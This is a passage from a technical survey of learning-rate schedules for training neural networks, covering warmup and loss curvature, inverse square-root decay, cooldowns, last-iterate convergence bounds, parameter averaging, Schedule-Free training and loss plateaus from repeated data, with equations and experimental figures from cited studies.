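In *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) measured this curvature while training image classifiers, language models and translation models. Training succeeded only when the parameters moved into a region where the steepest curvature was at or below about $2/\eta$. One image classifier diverged within three steps at a learning rate of 0.1. When the rate rose to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, the curvature fell along the way and training succeeded.

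Gilmer and colleagues explain that a rate far above the limit makes the model diverge, but a rate slightly above it only makes training unstable until the parameters reach a flatter region. By raising the rate gradually, warmup keeps it near the limit and moves the model towards regions that tolerate larger steps. In their measurements, the curvature stayed close to $2/\eta$ for much of the warmup, regardless of the warmup's length. An initialization method that starts the network in a flat region had the same benefit. Some networks gained nothing from warmup at the rates tested, and the translation models diverged with warmups of 0, 400 and 4,000 steps.

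Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, describe the push with a small model from earlier work. It follows the distance $x_t$ from the minimum along the steepest direction and the curvature $\lambda_t$ in that direction:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda_t)\,x_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta_t\,(p - q\,x_t^2).$$

The constant $p$ describes how the curvature tends to rise or fall on its own, and $q$ is positive. When the learning rate exceeds the limit, $x_t$ grows and the loss jumps. Once $x_t$ is large enough, the term $-q\,x_t^2$ lowers the curvature until $\eta_t\lambda_t$ is below 2 again, and the loss recovers. If the learning rate is too far above the limit, the swings in $x_t$ can grow too fast for this term to correct them.

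Kalra and Barkeshli tested warmup on several kinds of network, with both SGD and Adam. Its largest benefit by far was letting the network tolerate a higher peak learning rate. For a given peak, a longer warmup helped only marginally, by keeping the run further from divergence. With Adam, the relevant curvature is measured after Adam rescales each parameter's step, and it typically starts high. They obtained similar benefits by changing the initial value of Adam's average of squared gradients, and in some cases a better choice of initial learning rate made warmup unnecessary.

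Newer theory tries to derive a rising rate from properties of the loss. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, assume that the curvature is at most

$$H_0 + H_1\,(L - L^*),$$

where $L$ is the current loss, $L^*$ is its lowest possible value, and $H_0$ and $H_1$ are constants. A safe learning rate is then proportional to one over this bound, so it rises by itself as the loss falls. The resulting schedule was less dependable in practice than the usual straight-line warmup. In a language model with 410 million parameters, even a peak slightly above the best one caused large spikes in the loss, although training eventually recovered.

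*Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) also lets the curvature vary during training. It proves that, in specific cases, warmup can speed up gradient descent over $T$ steps by a factor of order $T$, compared with a learning rate that never rises. Both analyses concern how quickly the loss falls from its high starting value, and neither gives a reason to expect small gains long after the warmup.

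### Can warmup cause late gains?

*Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) provides the best evidence that warmup can affect the loss much later. Topollai and Choromanska trained language models with 60, 100 and 350 million parameters for 128,000 steps, using a linear warmup followed by a constant rate. Little or no warmup was needed at low peak rates, but at high peak rates the best warmup length increased as training went on. In some pairs of runs, the run with the longer warmup was behind when both warmups had ended but overtook the other run later.

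Their best runs had high peak learning rates and warmed up for 23 to 39 percent of all steps. The shortest warmup that prevented divergence was often far shorter than the one that gave the lowest loss, so stability alone cannot explain the benefit of a longer warmup.

They explain the reversal with gradient descent on a parabola with several directions. If $\eta\lambda$ is 1.99 in one direction at the peak, each step multiplies the loss in that direction by $0.99^2$, or about 0.98, so the error shrinks slowly. During warmup, the rate passes through lower values at which the same error shrinks quickly. On average, one warmup step reduces this error as much as about 100 steps at the peak. In a flat direction, an average warmup step makes half as much progress as a peak step. A longer warmup therefore slows early progress but leaves less error in the steepest directions.

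Batch noise can produce the same reversal even far from the stability limit. Large steps in a steep direction transfer some error to flat directions, where it fades slowly. In a two-direction example, Topollai and Choromanska found that the loss with a 20-step warmup was higher than without warmup until step 25, but later settled at about a quarter of the no-warmup loss. It is still unclear which of the two mechanisms matters in real networks.

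The practical gain depends strongly on the peak. In their longest experiment, a 100-million-parameter model trained for one million steps:

| Peak rate | Loss with 1,000 warmup steps | Loss with a long warmup | Length of the long warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.311 | 3.312 | 1,200 |
| 0.002 | 3.402 | 3.336 | 160,000 |
| 0.005 | 3.322 | 3.303 | 392,900 |

Their method predicted the "long" warmup lengths from shorter runs, which is why the one at the lowest peak is hardly longer than 1,000 steps. At a peak of 0.002, the longer warmup lowered the loss by 0.066, but the loss was still higher than at the lowest peak with almost no warmup. Much of that improvement only made up for a poorly chosen learning rate. The best loss overall, at a peak of 0.005, was only 0.008 lower than that of the short-warmup run at 0.0005.

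Noise from the constant rate does not seem to explain the ranking of the warmups. When Topollai and Choromanska lowered the rate to zero over 5,000 steps, the best warmup length stayed the same in 22 of 30 comparisons and became longer in the other eight.

If the benefit comes from errors that persist near the stability limit, it should be smaller under inverse square-root decay. The learning rate falls to half its peak by the time the total number of steps is four times the warmup. A direction with $\eta\lambda$ of 1.99 at the peak then has a value near 1, where errors vanish almost immediately. This argument assumes fixed curvature, but a real network's curvature can rise as the learning rate falls.

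The late gains Popel and Bojar observed are consistent with warmup playing a minor role. Their eight-day run finished its warmup in under three hours, and changing the warmup's length within the stable range usually made no visible difference after the first day. The clearest exception was the run with 60,000 warmup steps and five times the default learning-rate setting, which took three to four days to catch up. Warmup contributes to late gains mainly indirectly, by making a higher peak learning rate possible and, where the peak is fixed, by raising the rate for the rest of the run. The slow decay and the power-law course of learning are more important.

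### A derivation for weight-normalized training

*Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (Yu, Ma et al., 2026) arrives at inverse square-root decay by another route. It studies weight-normalized training, which rescales each block of parameters to a fixed length after every step. Most language models contain layers that rescale their inputs, so the output depends mainly on the direction of a parameter block rather than its length. Training then depends on the effective learning rate, $\eta/r$, where $r$ is the length of the block.

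To test this, Yu and colleagues compared weight normalization with weight decay, the more common method, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step and lets their length change. The two methods gave different loss curves under the same schedule, but the curves nearly coincided when the researchers matched the effective learning rates block by block.

This also means that a constant learning rate can act like a falling one. If each update has length $\eta U$ and is at right angles to the parameters, it adds $\eta^2U^2$ to their squared length. Without weight decay, starting from length $r_0$, the effective rate after $t$ steps is

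$$\frac{\eta}{r} = \frac{\eta/r_0}{\sqrt{1+\eta^2U^2t/r_0^2}},$$

which is inverse square-root decay in its shifted form. Topollai and Choromanska used no weight decay, so their "constant" rates probably fell in effect. If so, their results on long warmups may apply to inverse square-root decay better than the nominal schedule suggests.

For the derivation itself, let $m$ be the alignment between a block's current direction and the best possible one, measured as the expected cosine of the angle between them. An update adds some alignment, in proportion to $\eta$. It also makes the block longer, and rescaling the block to its fixed length shrinks the alignment it already had, in proportion to $\eta^2$:

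$$\frac{dm}{dt} = a\eta - b\eta^2 m.$$

The number $a$ measures how well updates point towards the best direction, and $b$ measures their size. Multiplying by $2m$ and completing the square gives

$$\frac{d(m^2)}{dt} = \frac{a^2}{2b} - 2b\left(m\eta - \frac{a}{2b}\right)^2.$$

The alignment grows fastest when the bracket is zero, which requires $\eta = a/(2bm)$. A better-aligned block has more to lose from each step, so the best rate falls as $m$ rises. If $a$ and $b$ are constant, $m^2$ grows in a straight line, and the best schedule is

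$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_0}{\sqrt{1+t/T_0}}, \qquad T_0 = \frac{1}{2b\eta_0^2}.$$

This is the same curve as Ma and Chen's. It holds for small steps and for a run with no prescribed final rate. The parameter $a$ need not be exactly constant, as long as its ratio to its running root mean square stays nearly fixed.

Yu and colleagues checked these conditions in a language model that uses 110 million of its 4.7 billion parameters for each token. The measured $b$ varied by less than 1 percent, and the ratio for $a$ stayed between 1.07 and 1.18. Since the best direction is unknown, they substituted the direction of steepest descent on each batch. They also chose the time scale $T_0$ themselves, so the close match they report supports the shape of the curve but not its speed.

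A more serious limitation is that the derivation describes each block by a single number, so the schedule that gains most at each step is also the best for every horizon. Wu and colleagues had shown that this is false when the gradients are noisy and the loss has both steep and flat directions, because the greedy schedule lowers the learning rate too early. The derivation also maximizes alignment, and Yu and colleagues leave the exact connection between alignment and loss to future work.

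In practice the curve ends too high. With the measured values, the rate would still be about a third of its peak at the end of their run, which would leave a lot of noise. They therefore shifted and stretched the curve so that it reaches a rate near zero at a chosen final step $K$:

$$f(k) = \frac{q(k)-q(K)}{1-q(K)}, \qquad q(k) = \left(1+\frac{k}{T_0}\right)^{-1/2}, \qquad T_0 = \frac{K}{8}.$$

Here $k$ counts the steps after warmup, and $f(k)$ is the fraction of the gap between the peak and final learning rates that remains at step $k$. Halfway through the decay, the learning rate is less than a fifth of its peak, compared with about half for cosine. The adjusted schedule, called AIR, requires the training length to be set in advance, so it loses the main practical advantage of inverse square-root decay.

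The experiments compared AIR with other decay shapes adjusted in the same way. All runs had the same summed and final learning rates and used 128 billion training tokens.

| Decay shape before adjustment | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.742 | 2.187 |
| Cosine | 1.740 | 2.185 |
| Exponential | 1.732 | 2.176 |
| $1/t^2$ | 1.730 | 2.175 |
| $1/t$ | 1.730 | 2.174 |
| $1/\sqrt{t}$ (AIR) | 1.730 | 2.174 |

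AIR also beat cosine in a larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, with a validation loss 0.011 lower. But in the smaller model, $1/t$ and $1/t^2$ did practically as well as $1/\sqrt{t}$. The experiments therefore support a steep early fall followed by a slower one, but give little reason to prefer the square root.

The last part of the schedule mattered most. Yu and colleagues took two schedules with the same peak, final rate and summed rate, whose training losses differed by about 0.005, and swapped one stage at a time between them. Swapping the late stage closed about 90 percent of the gap, while swapping the early or middle stage changed almost nothing. In another test, they replaced the last 30 percent of six other schedules with AIR's, which closed 42 to 83 percent of their gaps in training loss. Their equation gives a possible reason. When two runs share a late schedule, the difference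 in alignment between them shrinks by the factor

$$\exp\left(-b\int \eta^2\,dt\right),$$

where the integral covers the shared stage. This may also help explain why Popel and Bojar's runs with different warmups ended up on the same curve.

They then varied the shape of the final fifth of the decay, keeping its starting and final rates fixed. The rate fell in proportion to $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the fraction of this stage completed. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the rate stayed high for longer and dropped abruptly at the end. With $\gamma = 2$ or $3$, it dropped early and then stayed close to its final value. Both shapes raised the final loss. Exponents of 0.75 and 1 did about as well as AIR, so a roughly linear fall near the end was better than a late drop or a long tail at a very low rate.

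## The final cooldown, and averaging in its place

Inverse square-root decay reduces noise slowly, while a cooldown removes most of it within a small part of the run. The loss curve before a cooldown can be very misleading. *Daedalus-150M* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes a run that stayed at its peak learning rate until step 68,461. The loss barely moved from about step 20,000 onwards, and someone watching the run mistook this for a stall. Nearly all the remaining improvement came after the learning rate began its linear decay to zero.

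### The drop in loss

The effect also appears in much larger models. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run for a model with 8 billion parameters. Three times during the run, the developers branched off a copy and decayed its learning rate, with the decays ending at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Benchmark scores rose quickly once each decay began.

Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, made the standard comparison with cosine decay. They trained a language model with 210 million parameters at a constant learning rate, then lowered the rate linearly to zero over the last 20 percent of the steps. Training and validation loss both fell sharply as soon as the rate began to fall, and the runs ended with almost exactly the same loss as tuned cosine runs of the same length. The best constant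 rate was about half the best peak rate for cosine.

They show the size of the drop only in plots, but Liu and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments suggest a figure. Noise at the peak learning rate added about 0.066 to the loss in those experiments, and a cooldown could remove most of that. Schaipp and colleagues measured how long their model took to lower the loss by 0.01 without a cooldown. Late in the constant phase, it needed about 6,000 steps in a 100,000-step run and about 14,500 in a 200,000-step run. At that pace, a gain of 0.066 would take roughly 40,000 more steps in the shorter run or 96,000 in the longer one. This comparison is rough because the models and data differed.

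Better data also causes some of the drop in published curves. *MiniLingua* (2025), on a small model for European languages, attributes its sharp fall in loss to better data introduced for the final 10 percent of training. The developers also lowered the learning rate to zero over that stretch, so the curve doesn't show how much each change contributed. Hägele and colleagues kept the data mixture the same throughout and still saw the drop.

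A cooldown has to last long enough for the parameters to settle. Hägele and colleagues found that a 124-million-parameter model did better than it did with a cosine schedule once the cooldown took up between 10 and 20 percent of the run, and that a much longer cooldown helped little. In a run of 200,000 steps, 10,000 cooldown steps were nearly enough to match cosine, so the required share seems to shrink as runs get longer. The share also depends on the network. Belloni and colleagues used 20 percent for their language model, but their small image classifier needed at least 35 percent to match cosine.

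Dremov and colleagues found that the shape of the cooldown also affects the final loss, and that the validation curve closely follows the shape of the learning rate. Hägele and colleagues had earlier got their best results with a rate proportional to $1-\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the fraction of the cooldown completed. This rate falls to half its starting value in the first quarter of the cooldown. Dremov and colleagues did at least as well by immediately cutting the rate to 70 percent of its starting value and then lowering it linearly, so the square root isn't essential. Both shapes are close to linear near the end, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' results on the last stage of decay.

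Decaying the learning rate to zero does not always help. In *K2-V2* (2025), the overall magnitude of a language model's parameters stopped changing once the rate fell below 0.0000015, possibly because the updates had become too small for the number format. The developers planned further training and ended at a higher rate. Hägele and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and got an average benchmark score of 46.26 when cosine decay stopped at 10 percent of the peak rate, but 45.88 when it went to zero. A linear cooldown to zero scored 46.20. These scores come from single runs, and the differences are small.

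### A bound on the last iterate

The noise-floor calculation explains the drop on a parabola. Schaipp and colleagues explain it for every convex function, using a bound that Aaron Defazio and colleagues published in 2023. The bound applies to the last iterate, meaning the parameters at the final step, whereas much of the older theory concerns an average of the parameters over all steps.

Let $D$ be the distance from the starting point to the best parameters and $G$ a limit on the typical size of a batch gradient. For a run of $T$ steps with learning rates $\eta_t$, define

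$$S_k = \sum_{t=k}^{T}\eta_t, \qquad Q_k = \sum_{t=k}^{T}\eta_t^2 .$$

$S_k$ is the summed learning rate from step $k$ to the end, and $Q_k/S_k$ is a typical learning rate over that stretch. The expected excess loss of SGD is then at most

$$\frac{D^2}{2S_1} + \frac{G^2}{2}\left[\frac{Q_1}{S_1} + \sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\frac{\eta_k}{S_{k+1}}\cdot\frac{Q_k}{S_k}\right].$$

The $D^2$ term reflects how far the parameters have to travel, and it shrinks as the summed rate grows. $Q_1/S_1$ is the penalty for taking large steps over the whole run. The long sum is the extra penalty for keeping the last iterate instead of an average. In this sum, each step is weighted relative to everything that comes after it, so the steps near the end count most.

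At a constant rate $\eta$, the sum becomes

$$\eta\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac{1}{T-1}\right) \approx \eta\,(\ln T + 0.58).$$

The last ten steps contribute about as much as the 90 before them, or the 900 before those. A cooldown makes the learning rate very small near the end, so these late contributions almost vanish and the logarithm disappears.

With the best constant rate, the bound is

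$$\frac{DG}{\sqrt T}\sqrt{1+H_{T-1}},$$

where $H_{T-1}$ is the sum in brackets above. For $T = 100{,}000$ this comes to about 3.6 in units of $DG/\sqrt T$. The formula that Schaipp and colleagues prove for WSD gives about 2.7 with a 20 percent cooldown, and in those units it does not grow with the length of the run. Their proof rounds up along the way, and adding the terms directly gives a lower value of 2.16. The table shows directly added values for several cooldown lengths, each with its best peak rate.

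| Share of the run spent in linear cooldown | Bound at 100,000 steps, in units of $DG/\sqrt T$ |
|---|---|
| None | 3.62 |
| 5% | 2.41 |
| 10% | 2.28 |
| 20% | 2.16 |
| 50% | 2.03 |
| 100% (linear decay) | 2.00 |

A cooldown over 5 percent of the run already brings three quarters of the possible improvement. This fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that short cooldowns nearly match cosine in long runs. If the run length is known, linear decay over the whole run still gives a better bound. Schaipp and colleagues found the same in a real model with 124 million parameters, where full linear decay ended at a loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with a 20 percent cooldown.

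### How far to trust the bound

Nothing guarantees that this bound holds for a neural network. The proof relies at every step on the fact that a convex function never dips below its tangent, and a network's loss often does. The proof also assumes SGD, while the language models were trained with Adam. Even for a convex function, the bound could have a different shape from the actual loss.

Schaipp and colleagues checked the last of these concerns by computing the worst convex function for a 60-step run. The loss on that function also dropped suddenly during the cooldown.

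The bound matches real curves in shape, but it can't be used to predict the actual loss because Schaipp and colleagues set $D$ and $G$ to 1. It does reproduce the drop during the cooldown, the near tie between WSD and cosine, and the fact that cosine needs about twice the peak learning rate of WSD. A more conventional bound, on the best iterate so far rather than the last one, does not resemble the measured curves.

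Its predictions about learning rates are better evidence, because they could have turned out wrong. The bound implies that the best peak for full linear decay is about twice the best peak for a 20 percent cooldown, and the 124-million-parameter runs matched this almost perfectly. It also implies that when a WSD run is extended to twice its length, the constant rate should drop to 0.525 of its old value for the extension, or to 0.375 if the length is quadrupled. Lowering the rate this way improved the final loss by about 0.01, as much as 6 or 7 percent more training would have. Ma and Chen also tried new constant rates for the extended part of a run, in a similar model, and found no substantial gain, so this small improvement may depend on the run.

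### Schedules that ignore the horizon

Inverse square-root decay does not remove the factor of $\log T$ from the last iterate's excess loss. Late in a long run, the learning rate hardly changes over the last few thousand steps, so the end of the run is much like that of a constant-rate run. Ma and Chen summarise the history. Shamir and Zhang proved in 2013 that with a rate of $c/\sqrt t$, the last iterate's excess loss is at most of order $\log T/\sqrt T$. Harvey and colleagues showed in 2019 that the factor of $\log T$ is unavoidable for this schedule, even if the gradients have no noise. Averaging the iterates over suitable steps reduces the excess loss to order $1/\sqrt T$, the best possible for this class of problems.

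If the number of training steps is known in advance, the last iterate can do equally well. Jain, Nagaraj and Netrapalli achieved this in *Making the Last Iterate of SGD Information Theoretically Optimal* (2019) with a schedule that lowers the learning rate in stages towards a fixed end. That left open whether a schedule could do so at every step without knowing when the run would stop.

Kornowski and Shamir (2026), in *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal*, proved that none can. They first show that a schedule that is nearly optimal at all times must stay close to $1/\sqrt t$ at most steps, up to logarithmic factors. For any such schedule, they then construct a convex function with many parameters on which the last iterate's loss is too high by a factor of some power of the logarithm. The construction needs no gradient noise. It relies on the large number of parameters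 and on the schedule being set without knowing when training will stop.

They also show that the penalty for ignoring the horizon can be fairly small. A learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{t\log t}$ reduces the extra factor from $\log t$ to $\sqrt{\log t}$. At step 100,000, that factor is 3.4 instead of 11.5, leaving aside constant factors.

These results describe the worst function in a large class, and a particular model may be much easier. On a parabola, the noise floor is proportional to the learning rate, with no logarithm. The number of parameters and the kind of noise also matter. *A Minimax Analysis of the Last Iterate of the SubGradient Method* (2026) proves that without noise, the extra dependence on the length of the run disappears for any fixed number of parameters. But *New Bounds for the Last Iterate of the Stochastic subGradient Method* (2026) finds that this dependence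 returns with a single parameter and a constant learning rate if only the variance of the noise is limited. The theory explains why a cooldown can help under any horizon-free schedule, but experiments are needed to measure how much it helps.

### Inverse square-root decay with a cooldown

Adding a cooldown to inverse square-root decay solves the problem but requires choosing an end point late in the run. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, did this for image models to compare many training lengths without starting each run from scratch. They branched off linear cooldowns at several points during the run. For one model with about a billion parameters, the cooldown took 50,000 steps. They found that ordinary linear decay was still preferable when the length was known in advance, but that the flexible schedules came reasonably close.

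Ma and Chen's WSqD, published in July 2026, has the same structure and adds a proof. For a cooldown that takes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the run, the learning rate after the warmup is

$$\eta_t = \begin{cases} \dfrac{c}{\sqrt{t+T_0}}, & t \le (1-\alpha)T, \\[2ex] \dfrac{c}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)T+T_0}}\cdot\dfrac{T-t}{\alpha T}, & t > (1-\alpha)T. \end{cases}$$

The proof first shows that the stretch just before the cooldown contains at least one checkpoint whose loss bound lacks the extra logarithm. It then divides the cooldown into blocks, each about half as long as the one before. The learning rate also roughly halves from block to block, so the amount each block can add to the loss shrinks quickly and the total stays limited. The last iterate therefore reaches the optimal $1/\sqrt T$ rate. The constant in front is above 100, so the theorem establishes how the loss scales with $T$ but is little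 help in judging whether WSqD beats another schedule at a realistic length.

Ma and Chen trained a language model with 213 million parameters for 15,000, 30,000, 45,000 and 60,000 steps, with a cooldown over the last 20 percent of each run. They tried six peak learning rates at each length. WSqD did best at 0.0015 at all four lengths, while the best rate for WSD fell as the runs got longer.

When each schedule's learning rate was fixed after a pilot run of 5,000 steps, WSqD needed up to 10 percent less computation than WSD to reach the same loss. After a pilot of 10,000 steps, its advantage was only about 1 percent at 15,000 steps and 5 percent at 60,000. The gap shrinks when the rates are tuned closer to the final length, which suggests that WSqD gains mainly because its learning rate stays suitable when a run is extended.

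The similar schedule from *Power Scheduler* was slightly better than WSqD at every reported training length. The gap narrowed until the two were nearly equal at 60,000 steps. All these results come from one model size and one body of text.

### Why an average lies below the noise floor

Averaging checkpoints offers a way to remove noise without lowering the learning rate. Popel and Bojar gained about 0.2 BLEU from it, and the one-parameter model used earlier for the noise floor shows where such a gain comes from. Its update was

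$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,x_t - \eta\,\xi_t .$$

Solving for $x_t$ gives $\eta\lambda x_t = x_t - x_{t+1} - \eta\xi_t$. When this is added up over $n$ steps, all the intermediate positions cancel, and the average position is

$$\bar x = \frac{x_1 - x_{n+1}}{n\eta\lambda} - \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\xi_t .$$

The first part depends only on where the stretch began and ended, and it becomes negligible once $n$ is much larger than $1/(\eta\lambda)$. The second part is an average of independent errors with variance $\sigma^2/(n\lambda^2)$. The excess loss of the average is therefore about

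$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n\lambda^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2n\lambda},$$

compared with a noise floor of about $\eta\sigma^2/4$ for a single checkpoint. The learning rate has dropped out of the formula, and the excess loss keeps falling as $n$ grows. With $\lambda=\sigma^2=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, a single checkpoint has an average excess loss of 0.026. The average of 1,000 successive positions has an excess loss of about 0.0005, or one fiftieth as much. To get a noise floor that low from a smaller learning rate alone, the rate would have to fall to about 0.002.

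Averaging the parameters of several models, unlike averaging their validation scores, produces a better model than the ones averaged, because the jitter in their parameters cancels out.

The drawback of averaging is that the average lags behind the run. Along flat directions, the parameters are still moving steadily towards better values, so an average over the last $n$ steps sits roughly where they were $n/2$ steps ago. A shorter window reduces the lag but leaves in more noise. But averaging doesn't slow the run, whereas a cooldown slows its progress along flat directions.

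### Averaging in place of decay

In early tests on language models, averaging recovered much but not all of the gain from a cooldown. Hägele and colleagues averaged parameters over fixed windows and got the best results with windows of at most 2,500 steps. Their averaged models were far better than the raw models from the constant-learning-rate phase but worse than models after a cooldown.

Dremov and colleagues combined cooldowns with averaging by running four cooldowns from one checkpoint, each on different data, and averaging the four final models. The averaged model was better than any of the four, but one longer run with the same total computation beat it. The comparison used a small model after only a few billion tokens, when more training still brought large gains.

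Meterez and colleagues came closer to replacing decay altogether by letting the window grow with the run. They used an exponential moving average, in which the weight of older parameters fades gradually:

$$\bar w_{t+1} = \tau_t\,\bar w_t + (1-\tau_t)\,w_t, \qquad \tau_t = 2^{-25/t}.$$

The weight of a given step halves after about $t/25$ further steps, so the average always reflects roughly the same recent fraction of training. The formula doesn't depend on when the run will end. Hägele and colleagues had found that this kind of average did worse than their fixed-window averages.

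Meterez and colleagues chose all settings at 4 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data and then left them unchanged. With a constant learning rate, the averaged 150-million-parameter model's loss was at most 0.0051 above that of the separately tuned cosine runs, up to 32 times the Chinchilla amount. With inverse square-root decay, the largest gap was 0.0041. For the 300-million-parameter model, both schedules beat cosine at every length tested from 4 to 16 times the Chinchilla amount.

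Averaging was evidently removing most of the noise. The inverse square-root runs used

$$\eta_t = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{51{,}200}{t+51{,}200}},$$

so the smaller model was still training at about a third of its peak rate after some 400,000 steps. The experiments used no weight decay, and Meterez and colleagues warn that weight decay or much larger models could change the comparison.

Their theory suggests when the learning rate needs to fall even with averaging. They study linear regression with many directions, where the curvature of the $k$-th direction falls as $k^{-a}$ and its share of the initial excess loss as $k^{-b}$. If $b$ is no larger than $a$, much of the loss lies in flat directions, and a constant rate is best. If $b$ lies between $a$ and $2a$, the rate should fall as

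$$\eta_t \propto t^{-(1-a/b)}.$$

The exponent reaches one half, as in inverse square-root decay, only when $b = 2a$. Nobody has measured $a$ and $b$ for these language models, but the theory is consistent with the small difference the experiments found between the two schedules.

### Schedule-Free training

Schedule-Free training, which Defazio and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes the average part of the training process. The method keeps a fast-moving set of parameters $z$ and a running average $x$, and it computes each gradient at a point $y$ between them:

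$$y_t = z_t + \beta\,(x_t - z_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta_t\,g(y_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{z_{t+1} - x_t}{t+1}.$$

Here $g(y_t)$ is the update direction that Adam or another optimizer derives from the gradient at $y_t$. With a typical $\beta$ of 0.9, $y_t$ lies close to the average. An ordinary average over a whole run gives very poor results for neural networks because it includes parameters from the start of training. Defazio (2026) reports in *ScheduleFree+* that Schedule-Free training also performs extremely poorly unless the gradients are computed near the average.

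Hägele and colleagues found the original Schedule-Free optimizer sensitive to its momentum settings, and one choice of settings made the loss rise towards the end of the run. It did much better when well tuned, but a cooldown still matched or beat it. The original optimizer also fell behind at large batch sizes. Schedule-Free+ restores ordinary momentum within the optimizer, sets the learning rate automatically, gives later steps more weight in the average and raises $\beta$ during long runs.

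The advantage of Schedule-Free+ depends on the length of training. With 1,000 tokens per parameter, it beat tuned linear decay in models from 120 million to 1 billion parameters. For the smallest model, a run with linear decay had to be 45 percent longer to reach the same loss. With 100 tokens per parameter, Schedule-Free+ beat linear decay at every size except the largest, 2 billion parameters. With 20 tokens per parameter, it was slightly worse than linear decay in the larger models. It beat WSD at every size with both 20 and 100 tokens per parameter.

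The 31 percent saving comes from a version that depends partly on the planned length of the run, because $\beta$ rises from 0.8 to 0.965 over that length. Schedule-Free+ also beat the other schedules in long runs with a fixed $\beta$, but Defazio gives no comparable figure for the time saved. The new method also differs from the baseline in several ways, so the saving cannot be credited to averaging alone.

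The validation curve of such a run has no hidden drop waiting at the end. Defazio fitted the loss of a 500-million-parameter model with

$$L(t) = 2.07 + \frac{20.3}{\sqrt{t+377}},$$

using only the part of the run between 5 and 15 percent of its length. The formula predicted the remaining losses almost exactly. By this fit, the model was still about 0.06 above its lowest possible loss after 119,210 steps, and the second half of the run had lowered the loss by only 0.024. Removing the noise leaves the slow power-law gains in place. The estimate of the lowest loss is less secure than the prediction of the curve, because it assumes an exponent of exactly one half, and a smaller exponent would imply a lower floor.

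Constant-rate runs with averaging can also keep improving after decayed runs have stopped. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) compares several versions of a diffusion model, the type of network behind most image generators, between steps 400,000 and 405,000. It tests every checkpoint on the same data with the same random noise, so even tiny changes are visible. The loss kept falling under Schedule-Free training and under a constant rate with averaging. In a model whose learning rate had already decayed, the loss rose slightly, from 0.43696 to 0.43760, and averaging that model's parameters gave no improvement.

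Anyone plotting the progress of a Schedule-Free run has to test $x$, the finished model. The software computes the training loss at $y$, where it is much higher than at $x$. A curve based on $y$ would therefore understate the model's progress, much as the constant phase of a WSD run does.

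## Plateaus with other causes

A validation curve can also go flat because the run has used up its data, the model is too small to learn more, or the learning rate is so low that the parameters hardly move. In these cases, training for longer helps little and sometimes makes the model worse. The cause is rarely clear from the validation curve alone, but it is often clear from the training loss and the effect of changing the learning rate.

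### Repeated data

Language models learn almost as much from a second pass over a text as from new text, but they learn less and less from later passes. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured this with more than 400 models in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). One model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times. Its final validation loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

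They fitted a formula for how much new text the repeated text is worth. If a dataset has $U$ tokens and the model repeats it $R$ times after the first pass, the equivalent amount of new text is

$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right], \qquad R^* \approx 15.$$

Three repeats are worth 2.7 passes over new text, and 15 repeats are worth 9.5. The total never exceeds the equivalent of 16 passes, so the loss levels off. Muennighoff and colleagues also saw the loss rise midway through training in runs of 44 epochs, which the formula does not account for.

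Larger models reach this point sooner on the same data. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained eight models with 14 million to 2 billion parameters on the same billion tokens. They did a separate run for each number of passes, so every result comes after a full learning-rate decay. The table shows how much the validation loss of two of these models differed from its value after one pass, in bits per byte (cross-entropy per byte of text instead of per token).

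| Passes | 127 million parameters | 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.046 | −0.065 |
| 4 | −0.074 | −0.090 |
| 8 | −0.088 | −0.045 |
| 16 | −0.091 | +0.120 |
| 32 | −0.087 | +0.496 |

The smaller model's loss changed by less than 0.004 between 8 and 32 passes, a difference that could arise by chance between two identical runs. This is a real plateau, and Popel and Bojar's translation model probably reached a similar plateau on 16 million sentence pairs.

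In another set of runs, with models of up to 361 million parameters, Chai and Xiong compared repeated text with the same amount of new text. For a model with $N$ parameters, repetition added about

$$\Delta L \approx 0.020\left(\frac{R\,N}{U}\right)^{1.07}$$

to the loss. Eight passes over a billion tokens would cost a model with 300 million parameters about 0.045 bits per byte. With six billion unique tokens, eight passes would cost it only 0.007. The number of epochs therefore says little unless one also knows how much unique data there is for each parameter.

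The clearest sign of exhausted data is a training loss that keeps falling while the validation loss stays flat or rises. Chai and Xiong saw this in models with 252 and 472 million parameters after 32 passes over the data. But a small gap between the two losses does not prove that training is going well. When they showed a model each portion of the data many times in a row, instead of once per epoch, the gap almost vanished, but the validation loss was up to 0.46 higher.

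A cooldown helps less when the training data is repeated than when it is new. In a model with 45 million parameters, using eight passes over the same data instead of new data had raised the loss by 0.113 bits per byte by the time the learning rate began to fall, and the gap grew to 0.169 during the decay. Perhaps the smaller steps let the model fit the repeated examples more exactly.

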